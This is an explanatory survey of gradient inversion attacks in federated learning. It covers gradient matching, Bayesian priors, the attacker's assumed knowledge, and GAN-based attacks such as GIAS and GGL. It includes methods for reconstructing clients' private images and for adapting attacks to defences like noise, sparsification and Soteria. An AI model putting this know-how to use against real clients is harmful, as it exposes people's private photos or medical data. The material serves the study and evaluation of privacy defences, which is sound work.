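# Generative priors and auxiliary knowledge in gradient inversion attacks

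## What is a gradient inversion attack, and why does it need a prior?

A gradient inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct private training data from the model update that the data's owner sent to a central server. It targets federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train one shared machine-learning model by keeping their data and sending only updates. The clients may be phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but private, or hospitals that cannot pool their patients' records.

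*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "federated learning" and two protocols for it. In each round of either protocol, the server sends the current model to a selection of clients, each client computes something on its own data and sends the result back, and the server combines the results into the next model. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient over its local data. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that measures how much the model's error on the data would change if that parameter changed slightly. A training step uses the gradient to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps before it reports back, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments.

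McMahan and colleagues argued for the method partly on privacy grounds. They pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data it was computed from, and expected it to contain much less. They noted an exception for models that take word counts as input, where the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

### What the server receives

Under FedSGD, the server receives the gradient itself. Under FedAvg, *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains, the server subtracts the model it sent out from the model that came back, and the difference is the accumulated result of several small steps. A client that makes E passes over N examples in mini-batches of size B takes E × N / B steps. The server also has the model and, according to *SoK*, can readily find out the dimensions of the data and the number of examples.

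Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and only analyses the updates it receives. Clients cannot detect this analysis. A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the updates leak more information. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) remark in *Inverting Gradients* that the attack becomes nearly trivial if the server can choose any architecture, but a client who inspects the model may notice the change.

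### Matching the gradient

The usual attack guesses the training data and then repeatedly corrects the guess. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) turned this idea into a stand-alone attack and recovered small images almost exactly from networks with random weights and smooth activation functions. A year later, Geiping and colleagues extended it to standard deep networks, including trained ones, and to ImageNet-sized photographs.

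Write g for the gradient that the server observed, x for a candidate input, y for its label and ∇L(x, y) for the gradient that the candidate would produce. The attacker looks for

x̂ = the x that minimizes D(∇L(x, y), g) + λR(x)

Here D measures the distance between two gradients. Zhu and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance, while Geiping and colleagues used cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions. R is a regularizer that penalizes candidates the attacker considers implausible for reasons unrelated to the gradient, and λ sets its weight.

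The attacker starts with a candidate image, often random noise. In each iteration, they run the candidate through their copy of the model, compute the loss against the label, and work backwards to the gradient the client would have sent if this image had been its data. They measure how far that gradient is from g and add the penalty. Then they compute how the total would change with each pixel and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. Unlike in ordinary training, the weights stay fixed and the data change. After hundreds or thousands of iterations, the candidate resembles the client's image if the attack works.

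For classification networks, the attacker can usually work out the label from the gradient of the last layer. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore outlines the attack as label recovery followed by image recovery.

FedAvg complicates the matching, because the attacker must simulate all of the client's local steps and compare the end results. Geiping and colleagues did this in a favourable case, a single image on an untrained network, and found that even 100 local steps did not hurt the reconstruction. But Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes harder as the number of local updates grows. The attacker also needs the client's learning rate and number of steps, which a server may not have.

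### Why the gradient is often not enough

In one simple case, a candidate whose gradient matches g perfectly is the client's image, and the attacker can find it without a search.

A neuron in a linear layer with two inputs computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If e is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, then by the chain rule the gradient is (e·x₁, e·x₂) for the weights and e for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input (x₁, x₂), as long as e is not zero. For example, if the input is (1, 3) and e = 2, the server receives (2, 6) for the weights and 2 for the bias, and the division returns (1, 3). Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, credit this result to Phong and colleagues. Geiping and colleagues generalized it to a single input passing through any network of fully connected layers, subject to a mild condition that rules out zero gradients.

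Now suppose the client trains on two inputs at once, (1, 3) and (5, 1), and both have the error term 2. The weight gradient is (2, 6) + (10, 2) = (12, 8), the bias gradient is 4, and the division gives (3, 2), which is the average of the two inputs rather than either one. Averaging the gradients over the batch, as FedSGD does, gives the same result because it halves both gradients. So do infinitely many other pairs of inputs with these error terms, since any pair of the form (3 + a, 2 + b) and (3 − a, 2 − b) has the same average. Examples are (0, 0) with (6, 4), or (3, 2) twice. The problem is underdetermined, meaning that more than one solution fits the observations. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general case in *ARES*, where the ratio is an average of the inputs in the batch, weighted by their error terms.

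A real layer has many neurons, and each adds both equations and unknowns, because the attacker does not observe the individual error terms. *SPEAR* (2024) writes the weight gradient of a linear layer as the product of two matrices, one holding the error terms and the other holding the inputs. An attacker can easily factor the gradient into two matrices of the right shape, but every invertible mixing of the factors gives another valid factorization, and only one of them contains the client's data.

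Extra structure can sometimes single out the correct mixture of factors. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative values, so about half of the error terms are zero in a freshly initialized network. A wrong mixture destroys most of these zeros. The *SPEAR* attack searches for the mixture that has them and recovers batches of up to about 25 ImageNet images exactly, but the computation required grows exponentially with the batch size.

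*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) goes much further with a different method. In the toy case, suppose that a second neuron responds only to (1, 3). The division at that neuron gives (1, 3) exactly. With this input and its label, the attacker can compute its share of the gradient at the first neuron and subtract it. This leaves (10, 2) and 2, and dividing again gives (5, 1). By repeating this step, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128.

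So batching several images does not by itself protect them, and attacking these networks requires no knowledge of what images look like. But both attacks require the data to enter through a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, and Geiping and colleagues note that image classifiers rarely begin with one. They usually begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The gradient of a convolutional layer is a sum over positions as well as over images, so the mixing from the toy case occurs even within a single image.

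If the gradient has fewer entries than the image has pixels, information is missing. Modern networks often have far more parameters than the image has pixels, but Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, still describe the problem as often underdetermined. They cite Zhu and Blaschko, who constructed "twin data", a different input that produces exactly the same gradient as the real one. Training can also make inversion harder. If a network has learned its task so well that the loss is flat for many inputs, their gradients are all zero and the attacker can't use them to tell the inputs apart. Geiping and colleagues add that this rarely happens completely in practice, and they could still recover recognizable images from the small gradients of trained networks.

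### The prior

When several inputs fit the gradient equally well, the attacker has to choose among them on other grounds. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, made this choice explicit. They asked what the best possible attacker would do, given the probability of each input and the probability of each gradient for a given input. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x was the client's input after the attacker has observed g is

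p(x|g) = p(g|x) · p(x) / p(g)

The denominator is the same for every x, so the attacker can ignore it. Taking logarithms, the best guess is the x that maximizes

log p(g|x) + log p(x)

This holds when only an exact match counts as success. If a close reconstruction also counts, the best guess is the centre of whichever small ball of inputs has the most total probability. Balunović and colleagues approximate this guess by averaging the same sum over points sampled from the ball.

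The first term measures how well x explains the observed gradient. If the client adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to its gradient before sending it, log p(g|x) equals −‖g − ∇L(x, y)‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. Maximizing it is then the same as minimizing the squared distance between the gradients, which is the attack's matching term. The second term is the prior, which describes what the attacker believes about the data before seeing the gradient. It takes the place of the regularizer, so a large penalty R(x) corresponds to a belief that x is improbable.

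Every attack of this kind therefore has a prior, even if it adds no penalty. In the Bayesian reading, the attack by Zhu and colleagues has a uniform prior, although they presented it as needing no prior knowledge about the training set. Under that prior, television static is as likely a training image as a photograph of a dog. Geiping and colleagues added total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and later attacks added batch-normalization statistics, which are averages of the network's internal features. A pretrained image generator is a far more detailed prior. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of attacks on vision transformers, gives the usual reason for using one, which is that the generator's input has far fewer dimensions than the image, so searching over inputs leaves fewer possible solutions.

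In the toy case, all the pairs (3 + a, 2 + b) and (3 − a, 2 − b) match the gradient exactly, so the first term is equal for all of them and the attacker's choice depends on the second. Knowing that all values lie between 0 and 5 rules out the pair (0, 0) and (6, 4), but infinitely many others remain. Suppose the attacker instead believes that the two values within an input tend to be close together, as neighbouring pixels are, and penalizes their squared difference. The true pair has a penalty of 4 + 16 = 20, while the pair made of (3, 2) twice has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the attacker picks the wrong pair. A prior helps to the extent that it is true of the client's data, and the attacker cannot tell from a perfect gradient match that the prior is false.

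A uniform prior doesn't favor any of the images that match the gradient equally well, so in practice the result depends partly on the random starting image. Zhu and Blaschko regard twin data as one reason the original attack is so sensitive to its starting point.

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Security and Utility in Federated Learning* (2022) uses the same Bayesian objective and notes that, in the limiting case where the update is independent of the private data, the attacker's belief after seeing the update equals the prior and the leakage is zero. The attacker can still produce a best guess, and with a good enough image prior it may be a convincing photograph that contains nothing from the client.

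### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers, who have the original image, mostly report three scores. The oldest is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images. A higher PSNR means the images are closer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and each tenfold reduction in the error adds 10 dB. Geiping and colleagues tested the older Euclidean attack on small CIFAR-10 images and found that it averaged about 46 dB on a shallow untrained network, where it worked very well, and about 7 dB on a trained ResNet, where it failed.

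SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two images window by window for brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark. Identical images score 1. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity. LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network, takes the differences between their internal features at several layers, weights and squares them, and adds them up. A lower score means the images are more similar. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of similarity and found that such features matched them much better than PSNR or SSIM did. Their standard example is blur, which changes the pixel values little and the appearance a lot.

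Scores such as PSNR can differ from how good a reconstruction looks to a person. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one, although their PSNR was lower, at roughly 14 dB compared with 20 dB. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) shows the opposite case, a reconstructed portrait with a PSNR of about 21 dB but none of the facial features that would identify the person. The background and outline, which make up most of the pixels, were right. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), PSNR and similar scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments of whether a reconstruction leaked information from the original.

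### The client's image, or an image of the same kind

Guo and colleagues distinguish pixel-level recovery, in which the attacker recovers the original image, from semantic-level recovery, in which the attacker gets an image of the same kind of thing. Zhu and colleagues give an example of semantic-level recovery in which an earlier attack, applied to a photographed house number, produced a recognizable 9, but a different 9 from the one in the training data. This difference may hardly matter for a house number, but for a face or a medical scan it determines whether the attack exposes a particular person or only produces a plausible image of someone else.

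Semantic-level recovery is also weak evidence that the gradient leaked anything about the image, because the attacker usually knows the label before the search begins. An image generator given the label "owl" will produce a convincing owl whatever the client's photograph looked like.

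## What outside knowledge do attacks assume, and how hard is it to get?

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Many gradient inversion attacks use a threat model in which the server has information beyond the model, the update and the size of the client's data. Some of this extra information goes into the prior, such as the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Other information, such as the client's labels or learning rate, helps the attacker work out which gradient a candidate would produce. A real server could get some of this information easily and some only in unusual systems, and papers do not always state these assumptions.

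### Smooth images

Total variation is the cheapest assumption, because it requires no data resembling the client's. In the form that Jeon and colleagues give, the penalty is

R_TV(x) = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Σ₍ₖ,ₗ₎ ‖x(i, j) − x(k, l)‖²

Here x(i, j) is the colour of the pixel in row i and column j, and the inner sum runs over the pixels (k, l) next to it. Suppose a row of four grey pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Only the middle pair differs, by 0.6, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. If the values are reordered as 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, all three neighbouring pairs differ by 0.6 and the penalty is 2.16. The attacker therefore prefers an image with a few clean edges to one whose values jump from pixel to pixel.

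To use a smoothness penalty, a server only needs to know that its clients train on photographs. Jeon and colleagues point out that the penalty suits only natural images, and a client can also deliberately break the assumption behind it. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested InstaHide, a defence in which the client blends each image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels before training on the result. Neighbouring pixels then often have opposite signs, so the images that produced the gradient are no longer smooth.

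Du and colleagues also count some regularities in gradients as easily available priors. Vision transformers, for example, cut an image into patches and attach a learned code for each patch's position. Similar images produce similar gradients for these codes, and one attack on these models uses this regularity as a penalty.

### Labels

The loss depends on the label, so an attacker with the wrong label computes the wrong gradient for every candidate. For a single image, the attacker can usually read the right label from the signs of the last layer's gradient. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's score for class n is pₙ − yₙ, where pₙ is the probability the network gives to the class, and yₙ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the second class is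 correct. The derivatives are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.5, so only the true class has a negative one. The attacker sees these derivatives only through the weight gradients, which for each class are the derivative multiplied by the features entering the layer. After a ReLU or sigmoid activation the features are never negative, so only the true class can have negative weight gradients.

*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended this method to batches. Averaging mixes the negative value from one image with positive values from the others, but the negative one is often much larger in magnitude. The attack finds the lowest weight gradient for each class and picks the K classes with the lowest values, where K is the batch size. It recovered more than 99% of the labels in ImageNet batches of 8 and about 98% in batches of 96.

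Those batches contained no repeated labels, which the method requires. This condition is reasonable for small random batches from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but impossible for a batch of 16 from CIFAR-10, which has only ten. Huang and colleagues note that neither this method nor the single-image rule behind it can determine how many images share a label. When they made the attacker search for the labels and images of such a batch together, which they describe as the worst case for the attacker, the reconstructions got worse. Du and colleagues report that newer methods can also recover the number of images in each class.

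Researchers still often give the attacker the true labels. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) does so throughout and cites earlier attack papers as precedent. The assumption is mild for single images but stronger for large batches with many repeated labels. It also leaves part of the leak unmeasured, since labels can themselves be private. Du and colleagues give the example of a user's purchase history.

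### Local training settings

To replay a client's local steps under FedAvg, the attacker needs to know the learning rate, the number of steps, the mini-batch size and the optimizer. The attack in *AGIC* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) approximates a multi-step update instead of replaying it in full, but according to Du and colleagues it still needs these details.

The effect of a wrong learning rate depends on how many steps the client takes. With a single step, a wrong rate changes only the length of the update, which makes no difference to an attack that uses cosine similarity. With several steps, each one starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the error also changes the direction of the final update.

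Researchers disagree on whether a server has this information. Du and colleagues write that it is typically unavailable. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) lists the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local iterations among the things an honest-but-curious server knows from its role or can easily find out. Both can be right about different systems. A company that writes the training software on its users' phones knows the settings because it chose them, whereas hospitals that run their own training may each choose different settings.

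### Batch-normalization statistics

Batch normalization rescales the features inside a network to keep training stable. During training, each normalization layer subtracts the mean of its features over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances, and uses those instead of the batch's values when the trained network classifies new images.

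The batch's own means and variances help an attacker in two ways. With them, the attacker can normalize a candidate exactly as the client normalized the real data. They also describe the private images, because they summarize how strongly each feature was present in the batch. Yin and colleagues turned this description into a penalty:

R_BN(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ*‖₂ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x) − σₗ²*‖₂

The sums run over the layers l, where μₗ(x) and σₗ²(x) are the means and variances that the candidate batch produces, and the starred values are the targets. Yin and colleagues used the client's exact statistics as targets in their main experiments. They also tried the running averages stored in the network, which any server has.

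On batches of eight ImageNet images, the attack reached a PSNR of 12.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.48 with exact statistics, and 11.2 dB and 0.63 with the running averages. Both versions started from random noise that scored 10.0 dB and 1.35, so the running averages preserved most of the LPIPS improvement but less than half of the PSNR improvement. Jeon and colleagues describe the gains from exact statistics and running averages as comparable, which fits the LPIPS scores better than the PSNR scores. The running averages were unusually informative here because the network had already trained on ImageNet. At the start of training from scratch, they contain no information about the data.

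Huang and colleagues tested what happens without the exact statistics. They examined the published code for the attack by Geiping and colleagues and found that it supplies the attacker with the statistics of the private batch along with the gradient. They then compared three attackers:

- an attacker with the exact statistics of the batch;
- an attacker who normalizes every candidate with averages over all the training data, which the clients release when training ends;
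- an attacker who recomputes the statistics from the current candidates at each step, and uses the released averages only as targets for the penalty above.

On a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, normalizing with the overall averages gave poor reconstructions. Recomputing the statistics worked much better, though some details were still missing. When the attacker knew the labels but not the statistics, reconstructions of these small images were moderately worse, with average LPIPS rising from 0.41 to 0.49 for batches of 16 and from 0.45 to 0.48 for batches of 32. On a single high-resolution ImageNet photograph, the attacker who recomputed the statistics failed to produce a recognizable image. Huang and colleagues tested only one attack, from 2020, because the code for the attack by Yin and colleagues was not yet available.

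Whether a server receives batch normalization statistics depends on the system. Yin and colleagues say that distributed training commonly requires clients to share them so the server can update the global model's normalization layers. Huang and colleagues and Du and colleagues reply that federated learning works without sharing them, and Du and colleagues add that a designer can easily replace batch normalization.

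Replacing batch normalization stops the statistics from leaking, but it also removes an obstacle for the attacker. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the normalization is a realistic assumption if the network has no batch normalization or normalizes with a fixed mean and variance, since nothing about the normalization is then hidden from the server. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that many studies attack a client whose network runs in inference mode, with fixed statistics, which makes inversion much easier than it is against a client that trains normally.

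### Data that resemble the client's

An attacker who knows the distribution of the client's data knows which kinds of images are common in it and which are rare. In practice, the attacker has example images, which researchers call auxiliary or surrogate data, or a model trained on such images.

An attacker can use auxiliary examples to train a network that maps gradients to inputs. The attacker computes each example's gradient on the global model and trains the network to recover the example from it. *Learning to Invert* (2022) takes this approach and argues that such an adversary can do more than attacks based only on matching the gradient suggest. The attacker can also train an image generator on the auxiliary data and search for a reconstruction among the images it can produce.

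An attacker can also download a pretrained generator and so needs no data or training of their own. Papers on such attacks often list no auxiliary dataset among their assumptions. *GUIDE* still counts the assumption as present, because someone needed suitable data to train the generator. That fairly describes what the attack depends on, although downloading a model is easier than collecting thousands of images.

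Papers differ on how hard such data are to get. Du and colleagues note that clients have no duty to disclose their data distribution, but that a server which knows the task may sometimes be able to approximate that distribution from open datasets. If the clients hold photographs of faces, for example, the server could use FFHQ, a public collection of portraits. *GUIDE* gives a similar example and specifies that the auxiliary data must be representative of the client's images but need not include any of them. *GI-PIP* (2024) argues that a server can reasonably hold or collect a small dataset, about the size of a validation or test set, to maintain the quality of the global model, and that nothing prevents a curious server from using it for an attack.

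The argument in *GI-PIP* is persuasive for an operator that checks the model on its own data. However, it only justifies assuming a small dataset, and training a good generator from scratch usually takes a large one. Public data are also much easier to find for faces than for a rare kind of medical scan. *GUIDE* describes access to surrogate data as a widely accepted assumption, but acceptance among researchers who design attacks is weak evidence that real servers have such data.

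*SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the group behind *GUIDE* that covers 107 publications, concludes that the practical value of these attacks depends on how closely the surrogate data match the client's. It adds that a need for strong similarity could limit the attacks' use, and that nobody had yet analysed the question systematically.

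### What "pretrained" can mean

Papers use the phrase "a pretrained prior" for three quite different amounts of knowledge.

The least demanding assumption is that the attacker has a public model trained on general images. To choose one, the attacker only needs to know that the client has photographs of some kind.

A model trained on public data of the same kind as the client's is harder to get, because the attacker has to know the task and a suitable public dataset has to exist. For example, Jeon and colleagues used a generator pretrained on human faces to reconstruct photographs of themselves.

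The most demanding attacks assume a generative model trained on the dataset that the attacked images come from. In their main experiments, Jeon and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 trained on ImageNet to attack images from ImageNet's validation set. Even if the generator was not trained on those images, it had learned from photographs in the same categories, collected in the same way. Few real attackers would have such a close match to a client's private data.

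The same generator can belong to any of these cases, depending on the target. An ImageNet generator is a general public model when the attacked images are someone's holiday photographs, but when a researcher tests the attack on ImageNet, the generator was trained on the victims' own dataset. To judge how much the attacker knew, a reader therefore has to check where the attacked images came from as well as which generator was used.

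Jeon and colleagues found that a generator improved reconstructions about as much as exact batch-normalization statistics did. They argue that the generator is the lighter assumption, because it requires only coarse, global knowledge of the entire dataset, while the statistics describe the exact batch under attack. The generator does require less detailed knowledge, since one trained on a million photographs doesn't reveal which four of them a client used in a given round, whereas batch statistics are computed from those four. But coarse knowledge is not always easier to get. In a system where clients upload their batch statistics as part of normal training, the server receives exact knowledge automatically and may still have no images that resemble the clients'.

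### Two ways to classify the assumptions

Du and colleagues rank the assumptions in six levels, according to how accessible each one is to an attacker in a practical system.

| Level | What the attacker has | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient, model, data dimensions, number of examples | The server readily has these |
| 1 | Priors such as the smoothness of images | These are established patterns or observations that anyone can use |
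| 2 | Data distribution | Clients need not disclose it, though open datasets sometimes give an estimate |
| 3 | Local training settings | The server typically doesn't have them |
| 4 | Batch-normalization statistics | Clients need not upload them, and designers can replace the layers |
| 5 | Power to alter the model or the protocol | Clients can easily detect the changes |

They call levels 2, 3 and 4 strong assumptions because clients in practice are not obliged to give the server this information, although an attacker might sometimes approximate or acquire it. They consider level 5 unrealistic. Labels have no separate level because most attacks treat them as known or inferred.

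The ranking is a useful first check on an attack, but the levels are not cumulative. The attack by Yin and colleagues uses batch statistics (level 4) without an auxiliary dataset (level 2), while a latent-space attack may use an auxiliary dataset without batch statistics. Level 2 also ranges from a few public portraits to a generator trained on the victims' own dataset.

Published descriptions can also place an attack at too low a level. Du and colleagues use the total variation penalty of Geiping and colleagues as their example of level 1, and credit Yin and colleagues with the first use of batch statistics. But in the code that Huang and colleagues examined, the earlier attack by Geiping and colleagues also received those statistics. An attack that appears to need only smooth images may therefore rely on level 4 knowledge when implemented.

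The survey by Carletti and colleagues distinguishes eight threat models and separates what information the server has from what it can do. The server can be passive (honest-but-curious) or active (malicious), with or without auxiliary knowledge. In the first five models, A to E, attacks aim to approximate the client's data. An active server with surrogate data can mount stronger attacks than one without.

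A single ranking hides the difference between what an attacker knows and what it can do. Du and colleagues rank the power to alter the model directly above batch statistics, as if it were a further piece of knowledge. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey, sorts attacks by whether the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious client, but these categories describe conduct and don't specify knowledge. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that the two vary independently. They describe two ways a malicious server can alter the model's biases, one that uses an auxiliary batch of data and one that uses none. The honest-but-curious server in *GUIDE* changes nothing in the protocol but has a whole dataset that resembles the victim's.

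## How does a pretrained image generator change the attack?

With a pretrained generator, the attacker adjusts the generator's input instead of individual pixels. Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce, so the search starts from something that already looks like a photograph.

The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2021 to 2023 and use a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from the real ones in a dataset. The attacker only needs the finished generator, a function G that turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image G(z). They look for

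ẑ = the z that minimizes D(∇L(G(z), y), g) + λR(z)

and take G(ẑ) as the reconstruction. The attacker matches the observed gradient g as before, except that they work backwards through the generator as well as the classifier to see how each number in the code should change. The penalty R(z) discourages codes that are unlike the random ones used to train the generator.

### Why a shorter code helps

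A pretrained generator reduces the number of unknowns the attacker has to recover, so fewer candidate images can fit the same gradient. Jeon and colleagues point out that DCGAN, an early GAN, produces a 32×32 colour image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, from 100 numbers. StyleGAN, a later and larger GAN, uses a code of 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers, while a 256×256 image has 196,608 values.

In the toy case from the first section, the client trained on (1, 3) and (5, 1), and the server could work out only that the two inputs average (3, 2). Suppose the attacker has a generator that turns a single number z, called a code, into the input (z, (z − 3)(z − 4)/2). It can produce both of the client's inputs, from z = 1 and z = 5. The attacker now has to find two codes instead of four values. The first entries must average 3, so the codes are 3 + a and 3 − a for some number a. The second entries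 then add up to a². They must average 2, so a² = 4 and a is 2 or −2, and either value gives the client's pair.

A generator that cannot produce the client's inputs also narrows the search, but to the wrong answer. For example, if G(z) is (z, 2(z − 3)²), the same reasoning gives (2, 2) and (4, 2), which also average to (3, 2) and match the gradient exactly.

### GIAS: search the code, then adjust the generator

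Jeon and colleagues called their 2021 attack GIAS, short for gradient inversion in alternative spaces. In the first of its two stages, the attacker keeps the generator's weights w fixed and searches for one code per image in the batch, so that the generated images together reproduce the observed gradient. This quickly produces plausible images, but the match then stops improving because no generator can produce every photograph exactly.

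In the second stage, the attacker freezes the codes and gives each image its own copy of the generator. The attacker then adjusts the weights of each copy until the images match the gradient more closely. The idea comes from photo editing, where researchers had found that a GAN often cannot reproduce a new photograph from any code, but can after small changes to its weights.

The second stage loses the advantage of a short code because it adjusts the generator's weights, which number in the millions and far outnumber the image's pixels. The result stays realistic because the search starts from a plausible image and the generator's architecture produces natural-looking pictures more easily than noise. When Jeon and colleagues adjusted the pixels instead of the weights in this stage, the match to the gradient also improved, but the images looked less natural.

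This is also why the code search has to come first, while the generator still restricts the candidates to realistic images. Jeon and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights first, or the weights and code together, would lose much of this benefit. Their argument is reasonable, but their comparison of search orders did not test either alternative with a pretrained generator.

### What Property 1 guarantees

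Jeon and colleagues also prove a result about the first stage, called Property 1. If the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the client's image x*, then any code that minimizes the gradient distance gives an image within a distance δ(ε) of x*, and δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

The proof relies on continuity. If the generator can produce an image very close to x*, that image's gradient is very close to the observed one. The best code's image must match the observed gradient at least as well. Since only x* matches perfectly, any image that matches almost perfectly must be close to x*.

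The result requires three assumptions:

- x* is the only image that minimizes the gradient distance;
- the network's activation functions and loss are smooth;
- the attacker measures the Euclidean distance between gradients.

The first is the most restrictive because Property 1 does not apply when twin data exist, and resolving that ambiguity is the main reason to use a generator. The theorem also does not cover the experiments, because they used cosine similarity and a ResNet, whose ReLU activations are not smooth. Finally, the theorem describes the best possible code, which the attacker's search may not find. Property 1 therefore shows that a good generator does no harm when the gradient already determines the image, but not that it picks the right image when several fit.

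### What each stage contributed

In the main experiments, Jeon and colleagues used their ImageNet-trained StyleGAN2 to attack batches of four ImageNet images scaled down to 64×64 pixels. The client's model was an untrained ResNet-18. They gave the attacker the true labels and used a total variation penalty throughout. They ran each attack from four random starting points and kept the result with the lowest final loss.

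| What the attacker adjusts | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 13.78 | 0.254 | 0.438 |
| Code z only | 14.27 | 0.311 | 0.323 |
| Weights w only, from an untrained generator | 14.70 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| Code, then weights (GIAS) | 15.58 | 0.390 | 0.302 |
| Pixels, with exact batch statistics | 15.52 | 0.351 | 0.365 |
| GIAS, with exact batch statistics | 16.31 | 0.431 | 0.286 |

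GIAS achieved a PSNR 1.8 dB higher than the pixel-space attack, which cut the mean squared error by about a third. The code search alone accounted for only 0.5 dB of this gain but for most of the drop in LPIPS. The generated images looked like the originals before they matched them closely pixel by pixel.

Most surprisingly, the weights-only attack raised PSNR by 0.9 dB, half of the full gain, even though its generator had never been trained on any images, so the attacker had no outside data. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, whose layers favour image-like patterns even with random weights. Part of what papers credit to a "learned prior" may therefore come from the network's design rather than its training. But the same attack had the worst LPIPS in the table, so pretraining still mattered a great deal for how the results looked.

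These scores are averages over ten samples, so the 0.06 dB difference between GIAS and the pixel-space attack with batch statistics is too small to rank them. Jeon and colleagues also warn that their version of Yin and colleagues' attack, which uses those statistics, may be imperfect because it lacks one of the original penalties. Combining the generator with the statistics gave the best scores on all three measures, which suggests that each provides some information the other lacks.

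The code search alone clearly beat the pixel-space attack on FFHQ, a dataset of portraits, but the gap was small on ImageNet. Faces vary less than the contents of ImageNet's thousand categories, so a generator can cover them better.

### Larger batches, sparser gradients and noise

Jeon and colleagues then made the gradient less informative in three ways. They increased the batch size, deleted the gradient's smallest entries (sparsification) and added Gaussian noise. GIAS scored higher than the pixel-space attack in nearly all of these tests. Its PSNR on batches of 32 images was about the same as the pixel-space attack's on batches of four, and so was its PSNR when the client sent only the largest 1% of the entries in each layer.

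Batch statistics lost almost all their value at a batch size of 32. A set of means and variances describes the whole batch, so it provides less information about each image as the batch grows, whereas a generator constrains each image separately.

GIAS did better on a gradient with a noise level of 0.01 than the pixel-space attack did on a clean gradient. At 0.1, noise could remove the generator's advantage. Jeon and colleagues concluded that noise remains a valid defence if the client adds enough of it, but that this much noise also slows training.

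### GGL: searching without derivatives

In *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a generator could compensate for information that a client deliberately removes from its gradient. Their attack, GGL, searches only over the code and keeps the generator's weights fixed. It first infers the label from the last layer's gradient. If the GAN can generate images of a chosen class, the attacker gives it this label along with the code.

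They tested GGL against four defences:

- adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1;
- clipping, which scales the gradient down if its length exceeds a limit, here 4;
- sparsification, which sets the smallest 90% of the entries to zero;
- Soteria, which removes the most revealing parts of the features entering one fully connected layer, here 80% of them, before computing that layer's gradient.

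The attacker responds by changing each candidate's gradient in the same way the client changed the observed one. For example, the attacker can count the zeros in the observed gradient to estimate what share the client deleted, then delete the same share from each candidate's gradient before comparing the two.

GGL also differs from GIAS in how it searches. Ordinary attacks compute the derivative of the loss and move in the direction that lowers it. Li and colleagues found that such a search gets stuck because the gradient distance, as a function of the code, has many local minima. They preferred an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which does not use derivatives. It repeatedly draws a set of random codes from a normal distribution, computes the loss for each, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes with the lowest loss.

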